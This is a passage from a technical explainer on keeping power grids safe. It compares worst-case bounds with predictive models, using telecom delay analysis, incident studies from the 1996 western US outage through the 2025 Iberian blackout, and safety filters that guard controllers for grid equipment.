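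| Robust, bound of 2.8 standard deviations | €432,708 | 17 MWh | 0.05 MWh |
| Robust, bound of 3.2 standard deviations | €419,282 | 0 MWh | 0 MWh |

The first two robust plans also had a small budget of uncertainty, which limited how many hours could be at their extremes at once. The profits exclude any penalty for failing to supply heat, which makes the plans with large shortfalls look better than they would with one.

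Protection was very expensive at the widest bounds. Widening the bound from 2.8 to 3.2 standard deviations reduced profit by €13,426 and avoided an average shortfall of only 0.05 megawatt-hours, a cost of about €270,000 per megawatt-hour avoided. Across the four seasonal days in the study, the robust plans without any shortfall earned 3 to 7 per cent less than the stochastic plans, which left some heat demand unmet on three of those days.

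The robust plan earned less because it kept a more expensive but flexible unit running in case heat demand changed. On the spring day, raising the budget of uncertainty from 2 to 10 increased that unit's running time from 4 hours to 24. The true gap between the methods may be smaller than reported, because Zugno and colleagues tested every plan with a simulation that let the operator adjust output as though the rest of the day were already known. As they point out, this favours the stochastic plan, which was designed on the same assumption.

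Prices can still affect the physical grid by changing how much power people produce or use. Suppose 50 batteries of 20 megawatts each charge when the price is below £50 and discharge when it is above. If the price rises from £49 to £51, they switch from drawing 1,000 megawatts to supplying 1,000, a swing of 2,000 megawatts. Even a tight bound on the price would not prevent this swing. The grid operator needs a bound on the power itself, which could come from the size of the batteries or from a limit on how quickly they may switch.

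Market schedules can also disturb the grid. Europe's hourly trading blocks, for example, cause frequency jumps. But an operator can predict much of that disturbance from the schedules, without forecasting prices.

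## When is it enough to bound the delays and outages of a telecoms network?

Bounding the delay of a telecoms network is usually enough if the bound holds and the controller that depends on the network acts slowly compared with the longest delay. It is not enough when messages stop arriving or carry wrong values, or when the network loses power because the grid has failed.

### How a late message becomes a disturbance

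A controller might adjust power stations according to the grid frequency. If the frequency cannot change by more than 0.1 hertz per second, a reading that is half a second old is wrong by at most 0.05 hertz, and the engineer can treat this error as another bounded disturbance. Lost messages also make the controller's latest reading older, so they can be handled the same way. If a sensor sends a reading every 0.1 seconds, each reading that arrives takes at most 0.2 seconds, and the network never loses more than two in a row, the latest reading is never more than 0.5 seconds old.

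Old readings also make the controller itself less stable. The simplest case is

x'(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

where x is the deviation from the target, τ the age of the reading and k the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. Without a delay, a higher gain always removes the deviation faster. With a delay, the controller keeps correcting after the deviation has gone, and overshoots. At the edge of stability, the deviation swings for ever as cos(kt), with each correction arriving a quarter of a cycle late. A full cycle lasts 2π/k, so this happens when τ = π/(2k). For a constant delay, the loop is therefore stable only if kτ is below π/2.

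An engineer who designs for a worst-case delay of 0.5 seconds must keep the gain k below about 3.1 per second. For a typical delay of 0.05 seconds the limit would be 31, so the cautious assumption cuts the permitted gain tenfold. If the engineer uses half the permitted gain in each case and a power shortage pushes the frequency down by 0.16 hertz per second, the frequency settles about 0.1 hertz below its target with the lower gain and 0.01 hertz below it with the higher one.

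The condition is slightly stricter if the delay varies. Suppose the deviation peaks at 1, and the controller keeps acting on that reading until it is τ seconds old. The deviation falls at the rate k during this time, reaching 1 − kτ. The controller then acts on the readings that followed the peak, each τ seconds late, and these lower the deviation by another ½ before they reach zero. If the delay now vanishes, the controller reads a new peak of size kτ − ½ on the other side, and the pattern can repeat with the signs reversed. The swings die out only if kτ is below 3/2. No other pattern of delays up to τ is worse, so an engineer who knows only that the delay stays below 0.5 seconds must keep k below 3 instead of 3.1.

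Many grid controllers need much less gain than this. A controller with k = 0.01 per second, which removes most of a deviation within a few minutes, tolerates readings up to 150 seconds old. If the network never takes longer than half a second, a better model of it would barely help this controller.

*Distributed Automatic Generation Control subject to Ramp-Rate-Limits* (2025) simulates generators that exchange messages to decide how to share a power shortfall. The message delays varied randomly across links and over time, up to a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps. The generators reached agreement in every case, though more slowly when the delays were longer.

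### How network calculus guarantees a delay

*Network calculus* derives a bound on a network's delays from limits on the traffic and on the equipment. The longest delay recorded in one month is not such a bound, because the next month may exceed it. *Analysis of Real-Time Networks with Monte Carlo Methods* (Mauclair and Durrieu, 2013) describes the two curves that network calculus uses. The arrival curve α(s) is the most data that can enter a switch in any period of length s. The service curve β(s) is the least that the switch will send on in that time while data is waiting. On a graph of both curves against time, the longest possible delay is the greatest horizontal distance between them.

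Suppose the traffic consists of a burst of up to 80 kilobits plus a steady 4 megabits per second. The switch may pause for up to 2 milliseconds before sending at 10 megabits per second. Clearing the largest burst takes 8 milliseconds, so even with the pause, no message waits longer than 10 milliseconds.

In a chain of two switches, another 8 kilobits can pile up while the first switch pauses, so the second may receive a burst of 88 kilobits. *Incorporating TSN/BLS in AFDX for Mixed-Criticality Avionics Applications* (2017) gives the general formula for the traffic that leaves a switch. Adding the separate bounds for the two switches gives 20.8 milliseconds. However, a burst that has queued at the first switch reaches the second spread out, so the two can be treated as a single switch with a 4-millisecond pause, which lowers the bound to 12 milliseconds. Specialists call this principle "pay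 burst only once".

Aircraft such as the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 use a form of Ethernet called AFDX, in which the equipment enforces the arrival curves. Each data stream has a maximum message size and a minimum interval between messages, from 1 to 128 milliseconds. The switches reject messages that break these limits, so the bound does not depend on every sender keeping to them. A grid operator that sends its data over a public mobile network cannot impose such limits on the other users.

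### Why observed delays are so much shorter

According to Mauclair and Durrieu, the worst delays manufacturers saw in simulations of the A380's network were only 10 per cent of the computed bounds. Boyer, Santinelli and colleagues report that delays on real aircraft networks were also "dramatically smaller" than the bounds (*Integrating end-system frame scheduling for more accurate AFDX timing analysis*, 2014). Engineers first suspected that the theory was too pessimistic, but later tests on realistic networks put its pessimism below 25 per cent. Together, these figures suggest that when the bound is 10 milliseconds, the true worst case is at least 7.5, even though simulated delays might never exceed 1.

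Most of the gap exists because the worst case is rare. It requires a message from every competing stream to reach the switches at about the same moment. Mauclair and Durrieu studied a small example with one switch and eight streams, which can line up in 576 billion ways. If all eight send at once, the last message takes 54 units of time to get through. In 100,000 random alignments, the longest delay for the first stream averaged 17.8 units. They put the chance of meeting the worst case below one in 100,000, about the smallest probability a sample of this size could reveal. As they warn, the figure also assumes that the streams are independent. The same assumption fails for wind farms in a single storm.

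Even on an aircraft, a cautious bound on delay leads engineers to build a larger network than they need. One remedy is to accept a small risk that a message will take longer than the bound. Ridouard, Scharbarg and Fraboul compare the guaranteed bound with simulation and with stochastic network calculus, which gives a delay that each message has at most a stated probability of exceeding.

Another remedy is to keep the guarantee but model the senders in more detail. Boyer and colleagues analysed a realistic network from the manufacturer Thales, with 104 connected devices, 974 streams and 6,501 delay limits. The usual analysis allows for every stream sending at once, although each device has a scheduler that spaces out its messages. Including the schedulers lowered the delay bounds by 26 to 42 per cent on average, depending on their settings. Part of this gain came from more precise mathematics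 that the researchers also introduced.

They deliberately left out the timing of the software that produces the messages. Including it could tighten the bounds further, but engineers would then have to revise the network analysis whenever that software changed. The scheduler belongs to the network supplier, so modelling it doesn't make the analysis depend on that software.

### Forecasting the age of information

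A controller can also measure the delay as it happens if each reading carries a time stamp. It can then use a model of the grid to estimate what has changed since the reading was taken. In the frequency example, a reading 0.05 seconds old is wrong by at most 0.005 hertz, so the controller need not allow for an error of 0.05 hertz. However, time stamps require synchronised clocks, and a controller that plans ahead also needs a forecast of when the next reading will arrive, which time stamps don't provide.

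In *Using AoI Forecasts in Communicating and Robust Distributed Model-Predictive Control*, Hahn, Schoeffauer and colleagues (2022) tested forecasts of the *age of information*, which they define as the time since the sender produced the newest data the receiver holds. This age resets to one step when a message arrives and otherwise grows by one at every step. A network controller decides who may transmit and sends each receiver a forecast of how old its data will be over the coming steps.

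The test simulated three vehicles driving in a line and communicating over an unreliable wireless network, with no grid involved. The second and third vehicles each received data only from the one in front, and had to stay close to it without any risk of collision. The data could be up to four steps (1.2 seconds) old. Hahn and colleagues compared vehicles that always assumed this worst case with vehicles that used the forecasts. When the first vehicle braked unexpectedly, the line stretched to 7.5 metres under the worst-case assumption but only 4.7 metres with forecasts. Later in the run, a long delay between the second and third vehicles made the third drop back as far as it would have without forecasts.

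This was a single run, and the guarantee holds only if the data is never older than forecast, which an ordinary forecast cannot ensure. The network controller treats a message as delivered once the chance that every attempt has failed drops below a threshold. If each attempt fails independently one time in ten, three attempts all fail one time in a thousand. At 0.3 seconds per attempt, data on a link in constant use would be older than forecast about a hundred times a day.

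To make the forecasts reliable, Hahn and colleagues assumed that changes in link quality were fully predictable, and they barred the network controller from revising transmissions it had already scheduled. Only someone who runs the network can impose that restriction, which resembles the constraint that kept each truck close to its announced plan in Hernandez and Trodden's simulation.

Joint simulation runs a model of the grid and a model of the network together. If a power line fails, hundreds of devices may send alarms at once and delay the command that would have contained the fault. An engineer who took the arrival curve from ordinary traffic would miss this delay. The simulation can reveal it, but covers only the scenarios that someone chooses to run, so the engineer still needs a bound for the rest.

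### When messages stop or mislead

Covering a total loss of service takes much more headroom than covering a delay. If the 100-megawatt power line's controller loses its link to the power station, the error is no longer held within 8 megawatts and can grow by 4 megawatts every five minutes. Covering an hour without corrections would take 8 + 12 × 4 = 56 megawatts of headroom, leaving 44 for scheduled flow. An operator would be unlikely to reserve that much all year for a rare outage, and would do better to install a fallback controller at the station, which would not need the link.

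False or frozen data can satisfy every delay bound. Suppose the reading on the power line freezes when the error is minus 5 megawatts. Every five minutes the controller corrects half of the error, so it adds 2.5 megawatts each time and 30 megawatts in an hour, regardless of the real flow. A time stamp does not help if the device adds it when sending the message, because the old value then looks new. Frozen measurements contributed to a large fall in Continental Europe's frequency in January 2019. To detect false or frozen data, a controller has to compare the reading with other measurements or with a model of the expected flow.

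### When the grid takes the telecoms network down with it

Engineers who treat telecoms delays as an outside input assume that the grid does not affect them. This assumption failed on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power and telecoms failed as a result. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a website for grid engineers. Batteries at Portuguese mobile sites last only two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*.

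Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to track mobile service during the blackout. Within two hours, the share of Portuguese users with no service rose from below 0.1 per cent to over 10 per cent, and that evening it exceeded a third. The share peaked at just over 16 per cent on MEO, nearly 30 per cent on NOS, almost 70 per cent on Vodafone and more than 90 per cent on DIGI. MEO had the deepest battery reserves. Service generally returned as the grid did, from north to south. In Spain, too, mobile outages closely tracked events on the grid.

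The blackout also undermined both limits that network calculus relies on. Home broadband stopped working, so people switched to their phones and mobile traffic surged. Meanwhile, sites were shutting down and companies were turning off 5G equipment to save battery power. A delay bound that assumed normal traffic and a full set of working sites would have failed.

A second network does not help in a blackout that outlasts the batteries of both. If two links each fail independently for one hour in a thousand, they fail together for one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years. A shared blackout makes them fail at the same time. Backup generators can fail as well. The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a large data centre whose generators began to fail hours into the blackout, and their failure disturbed global internet routing more than the original power failure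 had.

These figures come mostly from public networks. Grid operators often have their own links with separate backup power, so the greatest risk is to equipment they reach through public networks, such as small batteries and car chargers.

A guaranteed minimum duration of backup power is enough if it exceeds the time needed to restore the grid. Few mobile networks meet that standard. *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, finds that about 20 per cent of UK mast sites have backup for at least an hour and 5 per cent for at least six. Ofcom estimates that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone during a four-hour power cut would cost about £1 billion. About 90 per cent of power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, so four hours of backup would cover most local faults, but not a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal.

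The Spanish government has proposed a decree with longer times for more important sites, which Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) sets out. The table compares it with the policies of other countries, most of which Ofcom reviewed in early 2025:

| Country | Backup for mobile networks | Status |
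|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2 hours, or 4 in rural areas | Mandatory |
| Australia | 12 hours at a limited number of sites | Voluntary |
| Switzerland | Up to 72 hours, perhaps with reduced service | Under consideration in early 2025 |
| Spain | 4 hours of coverage for 75% of people by the third year; 12 hours at regional sites; 24 hours at core sites | Awaiting cabinet approval in October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No fixed duration | Guidance |

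Under the Spanish plan, the core of the network would outlast a 16-hour restoration, but many masts would not. A controller could keep its connection to the core and still lose contact with the devices it controls. According to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026), the decree will let telecoms companies share the cost of reinforcing the mobile network with mast owners. The British guidance, which Comms Council UK (2026) summarised in June, treats about four hours of backup power as good practice for fixed-network street cabinets. It gives no figure for mobile sites, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

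Vodafone (2024) told Ofcom that the most effective step would be to make the grid more reliable and reconnect mobile sites sooner after a power cut. The company has an interest in this answer, since others would bear much of the cost, but faster reconnection would also help the grid operator. To reconnect sites sooner, the operator needs a model of which power lines feed which masts, and which substations receive their commands through those masts. If a mast with a four-hour battery carries the commands for the substation that supplies it, the operator has four hours to restore that substation remotely before it has to send a crew.

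## How do bounds fail, and how do models fail?

A worst-case bound usually fails because one event causes several losses that planners had counted separately, or because the bound rests on an outdated extreme. A model usually fails because it leaves out something that turns out to matter, often in untested conditions. Investigations into six power grid incidents support this contrast, although the 2025 Iberian blackout involved both kinds of failure.

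### Several losses from one lightning strike

Grid operators commonly assume that only one large power station or line fails at a time. On 9 August 2019, the largest single loss that Great Britain's grid operator guarded against was 967 megawatts, the combined capacity of three generators near Saltend, in northern England. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, which the energy regulator Ofgem later said left a "narrow margin for error", according to Utility Week.

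At 4.52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* attributes the power cut to the combined loss of two large power stations and many small local generators. TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* puts the losses at 737 megawatts from the Hornsea offshore wind farm, 641 from the Little Barford gas power station and about 500 from the small generators. Small generators have protection that disconnects them when they appear to be cut off from the main grid, and the lightning strike triggered this protection although they were still connected.

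Two of Little Barford's turbines kept running for a minute or more, according to Current±'s *Blackout investigation*. Excluding their 397 megawatts, the grid lost about 1,480 megawatts almost at once. When the frequency reached 49 hertz, over 200 megawatts of small generation also disconnected. Small generators accounted for 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts over the whole event, bringing the total loss to between 2,700 and 2,900 megawatts, nearly three times the reserve. Automatic equipment cut off customers to stop the frequency falling further. Networks' *Report finds lightning strike played a part in blackout* (2019) puts the number of customers cut off at 1.1 million.

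A wider bound would have helped, but the operator needed to know more about the small generators to set it. Ofgem noted that a fault on another line could have disconnected the generators near Saltend. Utility Week reports that small generators tripping at the same time could have raised that loss to 1,600 megawatts. The reserve was therefore too small even for the single failure the operator had planned for. A reserve of 1,600 megawatts would have covered the losses in the first few seconds on 9 August, but not the later loss of two turbines.

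Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several things that a plan treats as independent. Suppose two power stations each trip on one day in 1,000, and so would both trip on the same day only once in 2,700 years if the trips were independent. Now suppose that a share β of each station's trips comes from causes that trip both. If p is the chance that one station trips on a given day, the chance that both do is

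βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at one-tenth, this is about one in 10,000, or once in 27 years. Shared causes account for over 99 per cent of that figure, so making each station more reliable against its own faults would hardly change it. The operator would gain more by finding out what the stations have in common.

### Cold that had come before

In Texas in February 2021, the common cause was cold weather. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the state grid's record winter demand of 69,871 megawatts, was out of service for more than two consecutive days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). (NERC is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid.) Grid operators in Texas and neighbouring states had to cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate disconnection in US history. More than 4.5 million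 people in Texas lost power, some of them for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

A plan that treats power station outages as independent can make a loss of 34,000 megawatts look impossible. Suppose a grid has 500 generating units of 200 megawatts each, and each is out of service one-tenth of the time. If the outages are independent, the total out of service averages 10,000 megawatts, with a standard deviation of about 1,300. A loss of 34,000 megawatts would be 18 standard deviations above the average, which would not happen in the lifetime of the universe. But if severe cold raises each unit's chance of being out of service to one in three, the average loss is about 33,000 megawatts, and 34,000 is an ordinary result.

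The cold also affected the gas supply that many of the power stations depended on. Wells and processing plants can freeze, and many need electricity to run, so cutting power to customers to save the grid can reduce the gas available to its generators. A planner who set one bound for failures at power stations and another for gas shortages would have had to assume that both could reach their limits on the same day.

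A better weather forecast would have made little difference. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) records that the Texas operator issued a notice to prepare for the cold on 8 February, almost a week before the worst of it. This was also the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the reliability of the US grid. A cold front in February 2011 had also stopped both generators and gas facilities. An inquiry then made recommendations, but they "were not acted on", according to FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, quoted in Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*.

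Planners lacked a cautious enough bound on how equipment would perform in the cold. FERC and NERC recommended that owners build or refit power stations to work at specific temperatures based on records of extreme weather, and that they also allow for wind and precipitation, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC, NERC recommend winterization improvements*. Some utilities set their line ratings too high for hot days because they, too, neglect known extremes. In such cases, the operator has to widen the bound and also insulate the equipment or hold more capacity.

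### A frozen measurement and a change of schedule

Two separate problems caused the fall in European frequency on 10 January 2019. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) traces the first to 1.25 p.m. on 9 January, when a measurement of the flow on four lines between Germany and Austria froze. Germany's frequency controller kept responding to the old value, and frequency across the continent ran about 0.03 hertz too low on average. The second was the jump that market schedules cause on the hour.

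The frequency fell to 49.80 hertz at 9.02 p.m., according to Gridradar's *Frequency of continental UCTE grid drops to 49,8 Hz*. It was in the alert range for only nine seconds, and ENTSO-E (2019) maintains that the power supply was never in danger. Reserves across the continent responded, and industrial customers in France with contracts for such emergencies cut their demand, by 1,500 megawatts according to Next Kraftwerke's *Who is disrupting the utility frequency*.

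The industry association Eurelectric (2019) objected that the frozen measurement was the actual cause, and that ENTSO-E's recommendations put too much responsibility on the market. If the frozen measurement lowered frequency by its average of 0.03 hertz that evening, other effects accounted for the remaining 0.17 hertz, so the schedules were probably the larger problem. But without the frozen measurement, frequency would have stopped at about 49.83 hertz and stayed out of the alert range.

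The smaller deviation also used up reserve that the grid might have needed for something else. Continental Europe keeps 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, all of which is in use once frequency is 0.2 hertz from its target. A deviation of 0.03 hertz uses 15 per cent of it, or 450 megawatts, and this one had lasted more than 31 hours. Operators had enough reserve for either problem alone. ENTSO-E's later report, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, describes such deviations as usually small and harmless until they coincide with something else, such as the loss of a large power station.

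A model of the market schedules would have predicted when the frequency would dip, so operators could have prepared. It would not have revealed the frozen measurement, because nothing about the market had changed. To find that fault, the operator had to compare the reading with other measurements of the same flow. A wider bound that covered both problems together would have protected the grid without identifying either, but operators would have had to hold more reserve at every change of the hour.

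### A simulation of a stable grid

On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost a total of 30,390 megawatts. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, checked whether the standard computer model of the grid could reproduce the outage, but the simulated grid stayed stable.

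The blackout began when a line in the Pacific Northwest that was carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged towards a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, loading some to 115 per cent of their thermal ratings, and voltages in the area fell. About five minutes later, another line sagged into a tree, and the 13 generators of the McNary hydroelectric plant began to shut down one after another. Power flows between the north and south of the grid then began to swing. The grid started to split 75 seconds after the first McNary generator stopped.

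The danger of a swing depends on its damping ratio, ζ. Each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times as large as the one before, so swings die out if ζ is positive and grow if it is negative. At first ζ was close to zero, and the swings stayed the same size. It then fell to −2.66 per cent, making each swing about 18 per cent larger than the last, and finally to −7.62 per cent, making each about 62 per cent larger. At that rate, the swings double in less than seven seconds.

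The standard model had positive damping throughout. It also showed no decline in voltage, and after the McNary generators stopped, its frequency fell by only 60 per cent of the recorded amount. Kosterev and his colleagues had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- They replaced a simplified model of the high-voltage direct-current link to California, which in reality had stopped holding its power constant and had added to the swings.
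- They added the automatic controllers that raised output at three large hydroelectric plants, and so put more strain on the lines that were already overloaded.
- They removed the fast response of large steam turbines, which in practice may take minutes to raise their output.
- They added the voltage controls and limits of power stations on the lower Columbia River.
- They changed how demand responded to voltage, because much of it on that hot Saturday came from the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

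Most of these errors were structural. The modellers had left controllers out, so adjusting the existing settings could not have corrected the result. Such errors can be hard to find. After the first four changes, the simulated swings were still too well damped, and they came close to the recordings only after the fifth, which described demand differently. An incomplete grid model also contributed to the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest.

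The corrected simulation gave a final damping ratio of −6.35 per cent, close to the recorded −7.62. But the engineers had tested the model on the same event they used to correct it, so the close match doesn't show how well the model would predict the next event. Kosterev himself made this point about models of demand in a 2013 presentation, *System Model Validation*. He wrote that engineers can tune them to reproduce past events, but can predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

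*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes what changed after the blackout. The body that coordinates the western grid required owners to test their power stations and update the models of them at least every five years. These updates keep the models' settings accurate, and testing real equipment can also reveal controllers missing from the models. Utilities also temporarily used the corrected model to calculate how much power the lines could safely transfer. Such limits leave headroom, but limits calculated with the old model would have left too little, because the real grid could withstand less than that model predicted.

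### Customers who disconnect themselves

A data centre looks like an ordinary, steady customer until the voltage drops. Its protection then switches it to batteries or generators, and the grid loses the demand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand this way at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. NERC's *Incident Review* explains how it happened, and other sources place the event in Virginia.

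A device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Most short circuits clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it three times at each end. As a result, the voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. The grid's own protection worked correctly every time.

About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Many of the data centres had a control that counted dips and moved the whole site to backup power after three in one minute. The sites then stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect them by hand. Frequency and voltage rose, but not to dangerous levels.

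Grid planners traditionally prepare for the sudden loss of generation, and NERC observes that they had not prepared for losing so much demand at once. A conventional model that calculates demand from the present voltage would not have predicted this loss even with perfect settings. The third dip was no deeper or longer than an earlier one, but it had a different effect because of the dips before it. A model that also tracked earlier dips might have shown the utility that it could avoid most of the loss by spacing its attempts to reconnect the line so that no three dips fell within a minute.

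However, a model that added only the counting control would have been inadequate two years later. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand left the same part of the grid after a single short circuit. PJM, the grid operator, reports that the first 2,970 megawatts disconnected when the line failed. Voltage then rose because the grid was carrying less power. This rise made a second group of data centres, with about 1,100 megawatts of demand, disconnect too. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

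In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer who designs power systems for data centres, attributes the size of these events to companies repeating the same layouts and settings from site to site, which made the sites disconnect together. This is another common-cause failure, and a bound that assumed only one site could disconnect at a time would fail as easily as a model.

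Planners in Texas now use a bound where they have no reliable model. Savalia describes guidance under which they assume, unless the owner shows otherwise, that a data centre disconnects whenever voltage drops below 75 per cent of normal for at least 20 milliseconds and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. In Virginia in 2024, voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for at least 42 milliseconds, so planners using this rule would have predicted that data centres would disconnect at the first dip. The rule is cautious about low voltage, but it does not cover data centres that disconnect because voltage is too high, as the second group did in 2026.

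A third possibility is to require the neighbour to behave predictably. Since 1 August 2026, Texas has had rules on which disturbances large customers must withstand without disconnecting. These rules are a contract in the sense used earlier, and would make both a bound and a model easier to write. PJM expects similar requirements in NERC's national standards in 2027. But a contract helps only to the extent that the parties comply with it, as Spain had already found.

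### Voltage limits inside the power stations

Voltage problems, not a shortage of power, caused the grids of Spain and Portugal to collapse on 28 April 2025. Equipment on a grid supplies or absorbs *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. The voltage falls when equipment absorbs more reactive power and rises when it absorbs less.

Many Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) works through the effect for farms whose ratio of useful power to total power is 0.98, which absorb about 0.2 megavars of reactive power per megawatt of output. When large farms reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse, they therefore absorbed about 100 megavars less, and the already high voltage rose further.

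At 12:32:57, protection near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation that had been absorbing 165 megavars. This raised the voltage further, and 19 seconds later power stations elsewhere began to disconnect for the same reason, each loss making the next more likely. By 12:33:24, the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe and the grid had collapsed.

Grid operators routinely check whether a single failure would break a limit. Albustami and Taha point out that these checks calculate voltages on the main grid after it has settled, and leave out the settings of protective devices inside power stations. When generation near Granada disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, below both the Spanish upper limit of 435 and the usual European one of 420. The protection had measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it was too high. Even with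 accurate data, a check that includes only the main grid can't detect an excess voltage there.

But there is limited evidence that the models themselves were at fault. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, attributes the blackout to problems with voltage control and protection settings, and to slow manual switching. Grid models come up mainly in the recommendations. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel recommends that operators share models of how their grids respond to disturbances and save a common snapshot of the grid immediately after any major event.

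Several of the failures instead involved promises that were broken or protected too little. Spain let its main grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, but power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. That left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts before generators were allowed to disconnect, and some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Large conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than required, and such shortfalls had occurred before, according to Enlit World.

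The emergency plan was designed for a different kind of failure. It disconnected customers when frequency fell, which helps when generation is short but also lightens the load on the lines, and this tends to raise the voltage. Earlier that day, operators had damped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage. Both responses followed established plans, but a plan made for one danger can worsen another that occurs at the same time.

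More headroom would probably have prevented the blackout. In the panel's simulations, larger margins of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, whereas more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, would not have. A more detailed model might have shown where the margin was needed. Albustami and Taha propose one that calculates the voltage at each protective device, including those inside power stations, and uses bounds where data are missing. When they simulated the mechanism of the blackout on a 2,000-node grid, no power station that the model classed as safe disconnected within the period studied. But the test compared one model with another, so it does not show that the method would have worked with the data Spanish operators had.

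Those data had large gaps. Grid operators could not observe most rooftop solar panels, and in the final minute demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because panels switched off. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that nobody has published which simulation tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review and had an interest in shifting attention to the grid operator. Even so, without that information it is hard to say whether the control room would have used a better model in time.

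### Noticing the failure

An operator can usually tell when a bound fails. If the reserve covers a loss of 1,000 megawatts and generators supplying 1,480 megawatts stop, measurements show at once that the loss exceeds the bound, and a fallback such as disconnecting customers can start automatically. The warning may come too late to prevent the damage, but detecting the failure does not require understanding its cause.

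A wrong model can give reassuring results until an accident happens. In 1996, measurements from ordinary days did not contradict the grid model clearly enough to make engineers replace it. Engineers can look for such errors early by simulating each small disturbance and comparing the result with the recording. A model that passes may still lack a mechanism that only a larger disturbance would set off, such as a control that acts only after counting three events.

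Repairing a bound also differs from repairing a model. Widening a bound from 1,000 to 1,600 megawatts protects against any loss of up to 1,600 megawatts, even if nobody has thought of its cause. Adding a missing mechanism to a model protects only against that mechanism, but it may need no extra reserve.

### How small errors accumulate

Even a model that is almost always right may not stay right for long, as Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ shows. Suppose that in any hour, a grid model that has been right so far has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. A year has 8,760 hours, and

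(1 − 0.0001)⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 0.42

So the chance of a year without an error is about 42 per cent, and the chance of ten such years in a row is about one in 6,000. For a 99 per cent chance of an error-free year, the hourly probability would have to be below about one in 870,000, or roughly one error a century.

An error in the model does not always cause a blackout, because the affected line may be carrying little power or the headroom may absorb the mistake. The calculation therefore gives the chance that the proof's assumptions hold all year, which is lower than the chance that the grid stays safe. The same calculation applies to a bound based on past records, since the wind or the cold may exceed it in any hour. A bound set by physical limits, such as the capacity of a wind farm, does not become more likely to fail over a longer period.

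Errors also tend to come in groups. If the same model is wrong for ten hours at a time but for the same number of hours on average, the chance of an error-free year rises from 42 to about 92 per cent. Years with errors are worse, because the controller acts on false predictions for ten hours in a row.

The average error rate can also obscure how heavily errors are concentrated in the most important hours. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in each ordinary hour, but a 1 in 100 chance in each of the year's 88 most unusual hours, such as those of a severe freeze. The chance of an error-free year is then about 38 per cent, and about nine-tenths of the expected errors fall in those 88 hours. An engineer who tested the model on 1,000 ordinary hours would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no errors.

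## Can a gatekeeper use an external model without relying on it?

A gatekeeper can use a forecast to choose among actions that are already safe under a worst-case bound. If it permits riskier actions because of the forecast, safety depends on the forecast being right. Safety filters keep the choice of action separate from the safety check, and related methods limit how much following a bad forecast can worsen the outcome or detect when a forecast is wrong.

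### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* sits between the main controller and the equipment. The main controller can use any model, including an unverified neural network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in safety guarantee for controllers that learn by trial and error without a model, so the guarantee has to come from the filter. The filter lets an action through only if a fallback controller could still keep the system within its limits afterwards, whatever values the outside inputs take within their bounds.

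Suppose the 100-megawatt power line is carrying 90 megawatts, and the wind farms can raise or lower the flow by up to 4 megawatts in five minutes. The forecast is for a fall of 3, so the main controller proposes to add 8, which would bring the flow to 95 if the forecast is right. The filter does not use the forecast. It calculates that the flow could reach 90 + 8 + 4 = 102 megawatts, so it cuts the addition to 6, which keeps the flow at or below 100. From there, the fallback controller could lower the flow by 4 megawatts at every step, enough to offset the largest possible rise from the wind.

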